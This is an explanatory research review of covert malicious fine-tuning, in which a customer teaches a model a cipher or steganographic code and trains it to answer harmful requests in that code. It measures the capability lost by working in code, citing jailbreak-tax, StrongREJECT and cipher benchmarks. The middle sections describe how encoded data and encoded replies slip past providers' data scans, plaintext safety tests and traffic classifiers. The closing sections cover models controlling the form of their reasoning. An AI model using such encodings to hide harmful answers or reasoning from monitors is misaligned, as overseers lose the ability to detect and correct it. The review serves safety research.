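# How much capability a language model loses when its safety training is removed with encoded fine-tuning data

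## Fine-tuning services and the attack that hides harmful training data in a code

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training on a very large body of writing sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which continuation it produces. Before release, companies such as OpenAI and Google train their models further. This includes safety training, which makes a model refuse harmful requests, such as a request for a convincing phishing email. Some companies then let customers fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little more on their own examples. A fine-tuning API is a service that does this on a company's closed model without giving customers the weights.

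Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, showed that a customer of a fine-tuning service could remove a model's safety training without uploading any examples that looked harmful. They taught the model a private code and wrote the harmful training examples in it. The altered model then answered harmful requests in code, though it was less capable in code than in ordinary English. The size of that loss affects how dangerous the altered model is, because wrong answers are less useful to a criminal than correct ones.

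### What the customer controls and what the provider sees

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of inputs and desired outputs, such as a shopper's question about a refund and the answer the shop wants the model to give. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), which proposes a test bed for defences, writes the dataset as D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}, where each x is an input and each y is its output. Training changes the model's weights to make each y more probable given its x.

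It does this one token at a time. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes. A common word is often a single token, while a rare word or a string of random letters breaks up into several. For one pair, the usual quantity to minimise is

loss(x, y) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the wanted output and p is the probability that the model gives it, having read the input and the output so far. A token to which the model already gives a probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the loss. A token with a probability near 0 adds a great deal, so training pushes hardest where the model's own answer would have differed most from the customer's example.

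OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 training examples and recommends starting with 50. The customer writes the prompt and response in every example, uploads the file, picks the model to tune and can adjust settings such as the number of passes over the data. Minutes or hours later, OpenAI returns a name for the tuned model, and the customer uses that name to send the model requests, as with any other OpenAI model.

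The weights stay with OpenAI throughout. By contrast, Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) describes a cloud company that tunes open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download and alter) and returns the new weights as a file that the customer can run anywhere. Once the customer runs that file on its own machines, the cloud company cannot watch the requests. Halawi and colleagues point out that the provider of a fine-tuning API can inspect and change the uploaded data before training, and can later observe and filter the model's inputs and outputs.

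Providers check uploaded data before training on it. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a page from the GPT-4o era, describes an automatic scan for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the scan finds such material above a set severity, the training job fails and the customer learns which categories were responsible.

After training, the provider can test the model before deploying it. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and blocks its deployment if it gives harmful answers too often. OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning* describes a similar test across 13 categories, including illicit advice, threats and instructions for self-harm. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks a model that falls short in any of them.

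The provider can also run classifiers over requests and answers once the tuned model is in use. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), which announced that model's tuning service, mentions usage monitoring and continuous automated safety tests on tuned models. Because the provider runs the training, it can also mix its own examples of refusal into the customer's data. Halawi and colleagues thought that a combination of these measures dealt fairly easily with earlier published attacks on fine-tuning.

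OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost the option on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Customers can keep using models they have already tuned until OpenAI retires the underlying base models. Similar services continue elsewhere. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* still explains how to start a tuning job on Google's own models. Microsoft (2026) was extending its fine-tuning service for OpenAI models in April, but that was three weeks before OpenAI's notice and may not reflect Microsoft's current plans.

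### Why fine-tuning can weaken refusals

A model learns to refuse harmful requests during training, and further training can undo this. The loss above has no term for safety and falls as the model's answers come to resemble the uploaded outputs, so training on examples that comply with harmful requests makes compliance more likely. Harmless examples can also weaken refusals if training on them changes weights that the refusals depend on.

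The evidence on how much damage innocent examples do is less clear than some summaries suggest. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* cites work by Qi and colleagues in which as few as ten examples led models to comply with 80.8% of harmful requests, and it describes those examples as benign. Halawi and colleagues, citing the same group, describe ten such examples as adversarial. The figure is therefore weak evidence about customers who mean no harm. It is safer to say that tuning on a harmless task can unintentionally weaken refusals. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) makes this claim and adds that the tuned model stays competent at its task, so a provider who checks only task performance will not see that safety has suffered.

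Experiments on open-weight models suggest that a model in this state can still tell which requests are harmful. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on harmful examples in plaintext (ordinary readable text). On a benchmark of harmful coding requests, the attack succeeded between 97% and 98.5% of the time. The team also trained activation probes on the models. These small classifiers estimate whether a request is harmful from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

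Tian and colleagues scored the probes by AUC, which is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guesswork, 1 is perfect). In the late layers of all three models, the AUC stayed above 0.97 after the harmful tuning, and the curves for the original and tuned models nearly coincided. The tuned models therefore still contained the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but they answered the harmful ones anyway. Tian and colleagues caution that this does not establish that the original safety mechanism survived intact, because they trained a fresh probe for each version of each model.

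Lee (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found the same separation between harmful and harmless prompts in six checkpoints from four model families. Lee then copied the clean model's internal state into the compromised model partway through its computation, and the refusals came back. The compromised model's later layers could evidently still produce a refusal when given the clean model's state.

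A tuned model can also start to refuse and then comply partway through its answer. Tian and colleagues selected 32 harmful requests for which one of their tuned models had at least a 0.9 probability of opening with a refusal. The model still produced harmful content for 22 of them. Tuning on general harmful requests also broke refusals of malicious coding requests, which were outside the subject of the training data.

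All of this evidence comes from models whose internals researchers can inspect, mostly small ones, tuned on plaintext. Outsiders cannot repeat the probe experiments on a closed model. If the pattern carries over, harmful tuning mainly removes the tendency to decline and leaves most of the knowledge behind it in place. But it may also reduce a model's ability somewhat, even when the training data is in plain English. When Tian and colleagues added their defence to the harmful tuning, the models' average score on HumanEval, a test of writing working code, was 10.24 percentage points higher than without it.

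### Ciphers, steganographic codes and chain of thought

A cipher scrambles text by replacing letters or words with other symbols according to a rule. The simplest kind shifts the alphabet. With a shift of one place, a becomes b, b becomes c and so on, so "good morning" becomes "hppe npsojoh". Anyone who knows the rule can reverse it. Ciphers that swap letter for letter are weak by the standards of modern cryptography, and Halawi and colleagues note that about 100 characters of scrambled text are enough to break one. But breaking one still takes a language model a lot of work, and automated screening that does not know the rule has trouble telling what the text is about.

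A steganographic code hides a message inside text that looks ordinary and harmless. Suppose two sisters agree that only the first word of each sentence counts. One leaves the other a note: "Bring the big bag. Grandma wants rye bread. Flowers are half price on Friday." Anyone else would take it for a shopping note, but the other sister reads "bring Grandma flowers".

In an encoded channel, the user and the model write requests and answers in a cipher or a steganographic code instead of plaintext. The model has to decode the request, work out an answer and encode it. For a model trained mostly on English, "morning" is probably a single token, whereas "npsojoh", the same word with each letter shifted forward by one, will be split into several tokens that rarely, if ever, appeared together in its training data.

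Models often do better at the middle step, working out the answer, when they write down their reasoning, which is called a chain of thought. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then give 408. The chain of thought is made of tokens like any other text, and the model can build on it as it writes the rest.

Fine-tuning can stop a model from reasoning before it answers, even when the customer is honest. Google Cloud advises customers who tune a Gemini model with a thinking mode to turn the mode off or to its lowest setting, because in supervised fine-tuning the model learns from the examples and omits the thinking process. Google expects this to save money and perhaps improve results on the narrow tasks that most customers have in mind. But a tuned model may then answer at once where the original would have reasoned first, and any comparison between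 the two has to account for this difference.

### The covert fine-tuning attack

A covert fine-tuning attack uses encoded data to remove a model's safety training. The model first learns a code from harmless text, then learns to comply with harmful requests in that code. No single training example looks harmful to someone who cannot read the code.

Halawi and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2024 on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning API. OpenAI had given them early access as part of its external safety testing programme. The tuned model's compliance rate, the share of harmful requests it answers instead of refusing, was about 99% for encoded requests. It still behaved normally on ordinary English requests, so it could refuse a question in English but answer the same question when it was encoded.

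The split between plaintext and code defeated the provider's checks. A scan of the uploaded data found harmless plaintext and encoded text that it could not interpret. The safety tests used plaintext questions, which the finished model properly refused. Classifiers on live traffic could not interpret the requests or the answers because both were in code. Providers have other means of detection, such as activation probes, but the standard checks of 2024 did not catch this attack.

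GPT-4 itself matters less now because OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of the model's fine-tuned versions for 23 October 2026. However, the method works with more than one code. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* includes seven distinct successful attacks of this type, drawn from several families of code.

A compliance rate of 99% means the model almost never refused. The rate counts muddled or mistaken answers as well as correct ones, so it doesn't measure how good the answers are. Halawi and colleagues reported that communicating in code partly degraded GPT-4's capabilities. An attacker would therefore have a model that almost always replies, but that reads and writes less well in the code than in English.

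## What counts as a capability cost and how to calculate it

The capability cost of an encoded channel is the drop in correct or useful answers when the model works in encoded text, compared with a stated baseline. Suppose someone sends a tuned model an encoded request for a phishing email. If the model writes one, it has complied. The email is useful to the sender if it would fool its recipients, and capability cost concerns this usefulness. The email does harm if some recipients hand over their passwords, and it adds to the harm in the world only if the sender couldn't have got an equally good email elsewhere.

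Researchers have often treated compliance as if it were usefulness. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) re-examined several published jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests that its safety training taught it to refuse. One of them translated the request into Scots Gaelic, and its inventors reported that it succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, GPT-4 did not refuse, but its answers were mostly too vacuous or incoherent to help an attacker.

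### The jailbreak tax

The usefulness of a harmful answer is hard to measure directly, because only an expert can judge whether instructions for something dangerous would work. Even an expert can't tell how much better the model would have done without its safety training, unless a version without that training is available for comparison.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about biology or maths, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and marked the answers. They also knew how well each model had done before they made it refuse.

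Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The team made these models refuse either with a standing instruction or, for the two smaller versions, by fine-tuning them on refusals. The biology test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, which covers knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. The maths tests used 1,000 primary-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset and competition problems from the MATH dataset.

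For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic, the team instead had another model reword the maths problems to sound harmful, for example by turning apples into bombs while keeping the numbers the same. Claude refused 92.8% of the reworded problems because of its own safety training. Odd wording alone might confuse a model, so the team also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions and used Claude's accuracy on those as the baseline.

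The calculation uses three proportions. Write A(f, p) for the output of model f when someone puts question p to it through jailbreak A. Let y be the correct answer, and let ⊥ stand for a failure to get any answer. Then

JailSucc = Pr[A(f, p) ≠ ⊥]

JailUtil = Pr[A(f, p) = y, given that A(f, p) ≠ ⊥]

BaseUtil = Pr[f_base(p) = y]

JailSucc is the share of questions that the jailbreak gets the model to answer. JailUtil is the share of those answers that are correct. BaseUtil is the accuracy of the original model, f_base, which has not learned to refuse these questions. The jailbreak tax is the share of baseline accuracy lost once the jailbreak succeeds:

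JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered 79.2% of the WMDP questions correctly at baseline. If a jailbreak got it to answer only half of the questions, and 60% of those answers were correct, the tax would be (79.2 − 60) / 79.2, or about 24%. The unanswered half would not affect the result. Nikolić and colleagues wanted to keep the quality of the answers separate from the strength of the jailbreak. (One passage of their paper describes a jailbreak as successful when the answer is correct. That can't be what they calculated, because JailUtil would then always be 100%. The formula counts any answer that isn't a refusal.)

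### What Nikolić and colleagues found

The team tested eight jailbreaks, and the tax varied widely between them. It was highest for PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rephrasing the request until the target answers. With PAIR, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost 91% of its baseline accuracy on GSM8K, falling from 93.9% to roughly 8% of the questions it answered. The largest tax in any of the experiments was 92%. Claude lost up to 26% on the reworded maths problems, even though the rephrasing jailbreaks got it to answer more than 99% of the time.

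Fine-tuning on unencoded data caused almost no loss of capability. This result is the most relevant to covert fine-tuning attacks because it suggests that a model can lose its refusals and keep nearly all of its ability. If so, most of the loss from fine-tuning on encoded data probably comes from the encoding. But the fine-tuning data consisted of ordinary questions and answers in the forbidden subject, which may have helped keep the test scores up. An attacker's training data might not have this effect.

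A jailbreak's success rate was a poor predictor of its tax, and harder questions didn't consistently increase the tax. PAIR removed more than 80% of the Llama model's accuracy on the hardest level of MATH, and an even larger share on the much easier GSM8K. Larger Llama models didn't have a lower tax, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite among newer Claude models, so the Llama result may not hold for today's systems.

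Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks and did find a link between success and capability loss. They ran two tests in which refusal could not affect the score. In one, they applied the jailbreaks to harmful requests and gave them to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answered such requests anyway. In the other, they applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to damage the answers most. Nikolić and colleagues tested only eight jailbreaks, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation of this kind.

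None of the eight jailbreaks used a code that the model had learned through fine-tuning. The closest was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili, which also makes the model work in something other than English. But a large model will have seen some text in each of those languages during its original training. So these figures don't show how much capability a model loses in an encoded channel, though the tax is a good way to measure that loss.

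### Three common tests

Most measurements of capability in code use multiple-choice questions, because they are easy to mark.

- **ARC-Challenge** contains 2,590 school science questions, usually with four options. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, chose questions that two simple programs had both got wrong. One asks which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it (lustre).
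- **MMLU** has 15,908 questions across 57 subjects.
- **GPQA Diamond** has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Two experts answered each of them correctly, while most skilled people from outside the field got it wrong.

GPQA Diamond is a selection from a larger set of 448 questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts scored 65% on the full set. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, despite spending more than half an hour per question on average with full access to the web.

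Scores on small tests are noisy. If a model would get 70% of all questions of a certain kind right, its score on 198 of them, the number in GPQA Diamond, will usually fall between about 64% and 76%. On the 1,172 questions in the ARC-Challenge test set, the range narrows to about 67% to 73%. Giving the model the same questions in plaintext and in encoded form reduces the noise in the comparison, but a difference of two or three points on GPQA Diamond still means little.

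The measured loss also depends on how hard the questions are. A strong model could lose some ability and still answer most school science questions correctly. The same loss would show up more clearly on questions near the limit of its ability.

### Which baseline to use

A covert fine-tuning attack changes a model in several ways, and the choice of baseline determines which changes count towards the capability loss. Suppose a model scores 72% on an encoded four-option test after the whole attack. The table compares this score with others. All the numbers are invented.

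| Baseline | Score | Difference from 72% | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext, before any fine-tuning | 90% | 18 points lower | The combined effect of fine-tuning and working in code |
| Plaintext, after the whole attack | 86% | 14 points lower | The effect of working in code instead of plaintext |
| Code, after harmless training only | 75% | 3 points lower | The effect of the harmful training |
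| Random guessing | 25% | 47 points higher | How much ability the model still shows in code |

The original model's plaintext score is the natural baseline for judging how dangerous the altered model is, because it shows how well the attacker could have done with an equally able model that never refused. To isolate the effect of the encoding, researchers need the fine-tuned model's own plaintext score. Otherwise, they may blame the encoding for damage that fine-tuning would have done anyway.

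Halawi and colleagues tested their fine-tuned GPT-4 on ARC-Challenge in encoded text after the harmless training and again after the harmful training, which lowered the score slightly. The plaintext scores in their main comparison came from GPT-4 and two other models, none of which they had fine-tuned. Without a plaintext score for the fine-tuned GPT-4, the comparison can't separate the effect of the encoding from that of the fine-tuning.

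Changing the wording of a question can also affect the score. The largest Llama model got 95.1% of the GSM8K problems right but only 52.0% of the unicorn problems, though some of that gap may come from other differences between the two sets. If Nikolić and colleagues had used ordinary GSM8K scores as the baseline for the harmful-sounding problems, the jailbreaks might have looked far more damaging than they were.

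A fair comparison also gives the original and tuned models the same chance to reason before answering. Zhu and colleagues tested five Claude models, one of them in two settings, on GPQA Diamond without any jailbreak. The average score was 53.7% when the models had to answer immediately and 78.5% with the best of several prompts that let them reason first. On WMDP, which mostly tests recall, the gap was about one point. If a researcher lets the original model reason in plaintext but makes the tuned model answer immediately in encoded text, the apparent capability loss from the encoding could be about 25 points too high on a test like GPQA Diamond.

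Nearly all of these comparisons use harmless questions because the original model would refuse harmful ones. Researchers then have to assume that the loss carries over to harmful requests, as Zhu and colleagues explicitly do. The assumption is plausible when both kinds of question need similar knowledge and reasoning, but a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples might do better on similar requests and worse on everything else.

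### Points, percentages and lucky guesses

In the invented example, the model scores 90% in plaintext before fine-tuning and 72% in code afterwards. The loss is 18 percentage points, or 20% of the original score (18/90). Both figures are correct, but people easily confuse them. Halawi and colleagues, comparing two versions of their tuned model, describe a fall from 80.5% to 67.2% as a 13% reduction, but it is about 13 percentage points, or a relative loss of 16.5%.

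Both ways of stating the loss give the model credit for lucky guesses. On a four-option test, a model that knew nothing would still get about 25% right. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its score will be

score = k + (1 − k)/4

A score of 90% then corresponds to k of about 87%, and a score of 72% to about 63%, so the model has lost roughly 28% of what it knew. Subtracting 25 from each score before comparing them gives the same result more quickly: (90 − 72) / (90 − 25) = 18/65, or about 28%. The correction is approximate because models can often rule out one or two options and guess between the others.

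The correction can make a big difference when scores are low. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model Zhu and colleagues tested, scored 64.6% on GPQA Diamond without a jailbreak and averaged 39.1% across 28 jailbreaks, none of which involved fine-tuning. Its WMDP score fell from 82.2% to 55.1%.

| Test | Loss in points | Relative loss | Relative loss after correcting for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 25.5 | 39% | 64% |
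| WMDP | 27.1 | 33% | 47% |

In points, the model lost slightly more on WMDP. By either of the other measures, it lost considerably more on GPQA Diamond.

Guessing also limits how high the jailbreak tax can go. If the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had guessed every WMDP answer under a jailbreak, it would have scored about 25%, and the tax would have been only 68%. On GSM8K the model has to produce a number, so guessing rarely helps and the tax can approach 100%. A 50% tax therefore represents a much greater loss of ability on WMDP than on GSM8K.

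The measured loss also depends on whether unreadable answers count as wrong answers or as failures to answer. Suppose the test in the invented example has 1,000 questions, and the model produces 900 readable answers in code, 720 of them correct, and 100 strings of gibberish. If gibberish counts as wrong, the model's accuracy is 72% and the loss is (90 − 72) / 90, or 20%. If gibberish counts as a failure to answer, JailUtil is 720/900, or 80%, and the jailbreak tax is (90 − 80) / 90, or about 11%. Correcting the 11% for chance raises it to about 15%.

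An attacker who receives gibberish can see that the answer failed and ask again, so the better method depends on whether asking again works. If the second attempt usually works, the lower figure is closer to the attacker's experience. The higher figure is more realistic if the model garbles the same questions every time, because the attacker never gets those answers. A readable but wrong answer is a problem under either method, because the attacker may not notice the mistake.

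The lower figure can also be misleading if the model garbles its answers to the harder questions. The 900 readable answers are then mostly to easier questions, so the plaintext baseline should be calculated on the same 900 questions. If the original model got 855 of them right, its accuracy on them was 95%, and the loss in code is about 16%, not 11%.

Zhu and colleagues count every question. Their measure is

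relative degradation = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it)

Unanswered questions lower the accuracy in this formula, whereas the jailbreak tax excludes them. Zhu and colleagues also try ten ways of prompting the model, both with and without the jailbreak, and keep the best score in each case. They argue that a real attacker would look for the prompt that works best, and that using a single prompt would understate what the model can still do.

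Keeping the best of ten scores can inflate accuracy on a small test. Ten rounds of guessing on GPQA Diamond would average 25%, but the best of the ten would typically reach about 30%. Part of the reported accuracy of a weak model that can barely read a code could therefore be luck. Percentages from this method are not directly comparable with those from Nikolić and colleagues' method, even when both papers call the loss a jailbreak tax.

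Averaging only over codes that a model has learned can also be misleading. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* reports that its model could not reason in even a simplified version of RSA, a widely used encryption method. An average that excludes such failures describes the loss for a code the model can learn, not for one picked at random.

### Scoring long answers

An attacker usually wants more than the letter of the correct option. StrongREJECT, the scoring system that Souly and colleagues developed, is designed for written answers. It gives a language model the request and the response, and asks it to judge whether the response is a refusal and to rate how specific and how convincing it is. Both ratings run from 1 to 5 and are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

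score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal always scores 0. A response that earns 4 for being specific and 5 for being convincing gets (0.75 + 1)/2, or about 0.88. A vague, incoherent response that technically complies scores close to 0, so the Scots Gaelic answers would do badly. To score answers in a cipher or steganographic code, a researcher can decode them first.

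Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT with human ratings of 1,361 responses. A simple program that counted any response without a common refusal phrase as a success gave scores that were too high by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. StrongREJECT's scores were too high by an average of 0.01. More recently, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six scoring methods, all using the same language model as the judge, and found that their agreement with people differed substantially. StrongREJECT did well on both sets of responses in the study, but JADES, which breaks each request into smaller criteria, did better.

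These results give less reason to trust StrongREJECT for measuring a partial loss of capability. Many of the responses in Souly and colleagues' comparison were useless, and StrongREJECT was very good at recognising them. On responses that people considered at least somewhat useful, its ratings were off by about 0.2 on average, a fifth of the whole scale, though this was still the best result of any method tested. A model that has learned a code well will mostly produce responses that are at least somewhat useful, and a modest drop in their quality could be smaller than the error in the ratings.

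StrongREJECT also doesn't check whether an answer is true, so a response can score well for being specific and convincing even if it contains a mistake that makes it useless. Under the scoring instructions reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge should note any errors but choose the higher rating when in doubt. If working in encoded text makes a model write fluent answers with more factual errors, StrongREJECT may miss much of the loss.

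A high score doesn't show that the model has made anyone more dangerous, because an attacker could find the same information without it. The benchmark has 313 requests in six categories, and Souly and colleagues chose ones that a person with internet access could write a good answer to within an hour. This makes the responses easier to judge and avoids spreading dangerous information.

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of judging whether an answer is true, because each question has a known answer. But a model may recognise the right option even if it could not have come up with the answer unaided. It can also answer with a single letter, which doesn't show whether it can write several clear pages of encoded text. In Zhu and colleagues' two-step tests, the model received the answer options in plaintext after it had done its reasoning, so not everything it read was encoded.

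Small errors can also add up in a long answer. If a model gets each step of a 20-step set of instructions right 99% of the time in plaintext, and its mistakes are independent, all 20 steps will be right about 82% of the time. If its accuracy on each step falls to 95% in encoded text, that drops to about 36%. A test of single steps would show a relative loss of 4%, while the loss for the complete instructions would be 56%. This calculation overstates the loss if the reader can spot and fix a bad step, or if the instructions still work with a mistake in them.

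Zhu and colleagues found some early evidence that jailbreaks reduce capability more on longer tasks. They gave open-ended biology tasks to a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that did not refuse requests, and let it use tools and delegate parts of the work to other copies of the model. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%. The ordinary version of the model lost about 11% on multiple-choice tests, averaged over five benchmarks and all 28 jailbreaks. The comparison is rough because the sets of jailbreaks differ. The model also kept reverting to plaintext on the longer tasks when it was supposed to use the encoding, and Zhu and colleagues think a more skilful attacker might preserve more of its ability.

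## Why a model performs worse when it reads, reasons and writes in a code

A model using a code can lose accuracy when it reads the request, when it works out an answer and when it writes the answer in code. Researchers have some evidence on each, but most of it comes from models that first saw the code in a prompt and weren't fine-tuned on it. Since their weights never changed, any loss must come from the code and not from damage done in training. Fine-tuning on a code may make it much easier for a model to use, but these experiments can't measure that effect.

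### Reading: more tokens, and less familiar ones

A language model's tokenizer splits scrambled words into more tokens than ordinary ones. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) encrypted 501 English texts in nine ways and counted the tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer. The unencrypted texts averaged 96 tokens. The same texts in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet, averaged 238, about 2.5 times as many.

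This token inflation could plausibly make reading harder. The model learned the meaning of the token "morning" from a great many sentences. The fragments of "npsojoh" have almost no meaning of their own, so the model has to combine several of them to identify the word, and it has to do this across a longer text. However, a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer text also gives it more computation to work with.

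The number of tokens doesn't seem to be the main problem, because codes with similar token counts can differ widely in how hard they are to read. Maskey and colleagues asked seven models to recover the original texts from encoded versions. GPT-4o recovered 66% of the Caesar texts perfectly but only 12% of those in Atbash, which reverses the alphabet so that a becomes z and b becomes y. The two ciphers produce almost exactly the same number of tokens. Morse code takes 6.9 times as many tokens as plaintext, yet GPT-4o recovered 81% of those texts.

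Maskey and colleagues think familiarity explains the difference. Morse code and the three-place Caesar shift they used appear often in the text that models train on, and Atbash appears less often. They did not inspect the training data, so this is an inference, but it explains the Atbash result better than token counts do. Familiarity is a less convincing explanation for Bacon's cipher, which replaces each letter with a group of five As and Bs. No model recovered more than 1% of the texts in that cipher. Bacon's cipher is rare, but it also produces even more tokens than Morse, and the benchmark ran the groups together without gaps, so a model had to count symbols accurately to know where each letter began.

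The models also seemed to guess words from their context. GPT-4o's share of perfect recoveries was 16 percentage points lower on Shakespearean texts than on modern ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 9 points lower, whereas a program that converted one letter at a time would do equally well on both. Guessing works for common words but fails for rare ones, which are often the most important words in a technical request. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro turned a sentence about the discovery of CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool, into one about "the construction of blue box9", but got the rest right.

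A model that reasons before answering can partly make up for its unfamiliarity with a code by writing out the conversion step by step. After seeing one worked example of each code, o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, recovered 88% of the Atbash texts, while GPT-4o recovered 17%. But *CipherBank*, a 2025 benchmark with 2,358 decryption problems and nine encryption methods, found significant gaps in decryption ability even in models built for reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. These models are all old now, and current ones may well read ciphers better.

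Breaking a cipher is also a different task from using one. The models in both benchmarks had to recover the text, sometimes without the key. A model in a covert fine-tuning attack has already learned the cipher, but it has to respond to the text as well as read it.

### Decoding and solving at the same time

A language model passes every token through a fixed number of layers. If the model has to answer an encoded question immediately, it must both decode the question and work out the answer within those layers. Layers used for decoding may not be available for solving the problem. This is a natural explanation for the loss, but it's difficult to test directly.

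*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could learn a code from examples in the prompt. It replaced some of the tokens in each text with unrelated ones. In the reversible version, every "school" might become "apple". In the irreversible version, each "school" became a different random token, so there was no rule to learn. Both versions disguised the same tokens, so a model that did better on the reversible one had presumably learned something about the code.

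The tests used four datasets: two for classifying reviews as positive or negative, one for finding the most sensible ending to a passage, and one for identifying what a pronoun referred to. In the main comparison, four open-weight models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters received 20 solved examples before each question. The reversible code produced a higher score in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, a lower score in two and the same score in one. Its average advantage was about 3.3 percentage points, and the largest was 9.5.

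Fang and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow instructions and a 70-billion-parameter one, for a total of six models. Both did better overall than the basic 8-billion-parameter version, but the advantage of the reversible code stayed about the same. On some datasets, the advantage grew with more examples. On Amazon reviews, it rose from 4.7 points with five examples to 10.1 points with 50 for the basic Llama model.

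The models therefore learned part of the code, but it still lowered their accuracy. The basic Llama model's score on Amazon reviews fell steadily as Fang and colleagues disguised more of the vocabulary. Token inflation can't explain this, because the method swaps one token for another and leaves the text about the same length. Missing information might explain some of the drop, because with only 20 examples, a substitute may appear once or twice, or never, before the model has to interpret it.

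The team looked for decoding inside the model with the logit lens, a technique that turns a model's internal state at an intermediate layer into a ranking of likely next tokens. They disguised 30 common words and checked how the 8-billion-parameter Llama model ranked each original word and its substitute just before the substitute appeared. As the model saw more examples of the reversible code, its later layers increasingly favoured the substitute, but the irreversible code produced no such trend.

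Fang and colleagues call this evidence promising but weak. It suggests that the model had learned where the substitutes belonged, but it doesn't show that the model turned each sentence back into English before deciding whether a review was positive. Translating every sentence adds work, so whether a model does this affects how much capability it loses. With enough training, a model might learn to use the code words directly and avoid most of that work.

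### Reasoning in an unfamiliar form

Writing out a chain of thought would leave the layers less to do at once, since the model could decode the request first and solve it afterwards. But plaintext reasoning about a harmful request would reveal the attack to a provider who can read it, so the model has to reason in code or not write its reasoning at all. Leaving out the reasoning can hurt performance considerably. The Claude models that Zhu and colleagues tested on hard science questions scored about 25 points lower when they had to answer immediately.

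Reasoning in the code might recover part of that loss. A one-week course project in 2026 provides some indirect evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 answered arithmetic problems and questions that required several linked facts, but had to write their reasoning in rhyme, in short words, with a small vocabulary or in numbers alone. Restricted reasoning generally beat no reasoning, except that numbers alone gave no benefit on the linked-fact questions, perhaps because the models often gave a number from their reasoning as the final answer.

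In the same project, a small open-weight model did better on primary-school maths problems when it reasoned only in emojis than when it didn't reason at all. The emojis rarely seemed to mean anything. The people running the project suspected that almost any extra tokens give a model more computation, but that keeping to a strange format uses some of it up. These results are preliminary, and the researchers also deleted any reasoning that broke the rules, which may itself have confused the larger models.

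Models may have difficulty making even simple changes to the form of their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes tests in which 13 reasoning models had to follow simple rules while they reasoned, such as writing only in lower case or avoiding a certain word. The models followed the rules in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), who carried out the study with OpenAI, report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answers, so the low rate in its reasoning was not due to a failure to understand the rules.

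In the study, models followed rules about the form of their reasoning less often on harder problems and when they needed their chain of thought to get the right answer. If the same is true of codes, a model would have the most trouble reasoning in a code on the problems where reasoning helps most. But the study didn't measure how much accuracy models lost when they followed the rules, and it didn't train them to reason in the required form, as fine-tuning could.

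Newer models have much more control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three of the company's models on chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, followed the rule in 60.9% of them, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra solved a particle physics problem while alternating between capital and lowercase letters throughout its reasoning. Alternating capitals probably break words into unusual tokens, much as a cipher does, though a person can still read the text easily.

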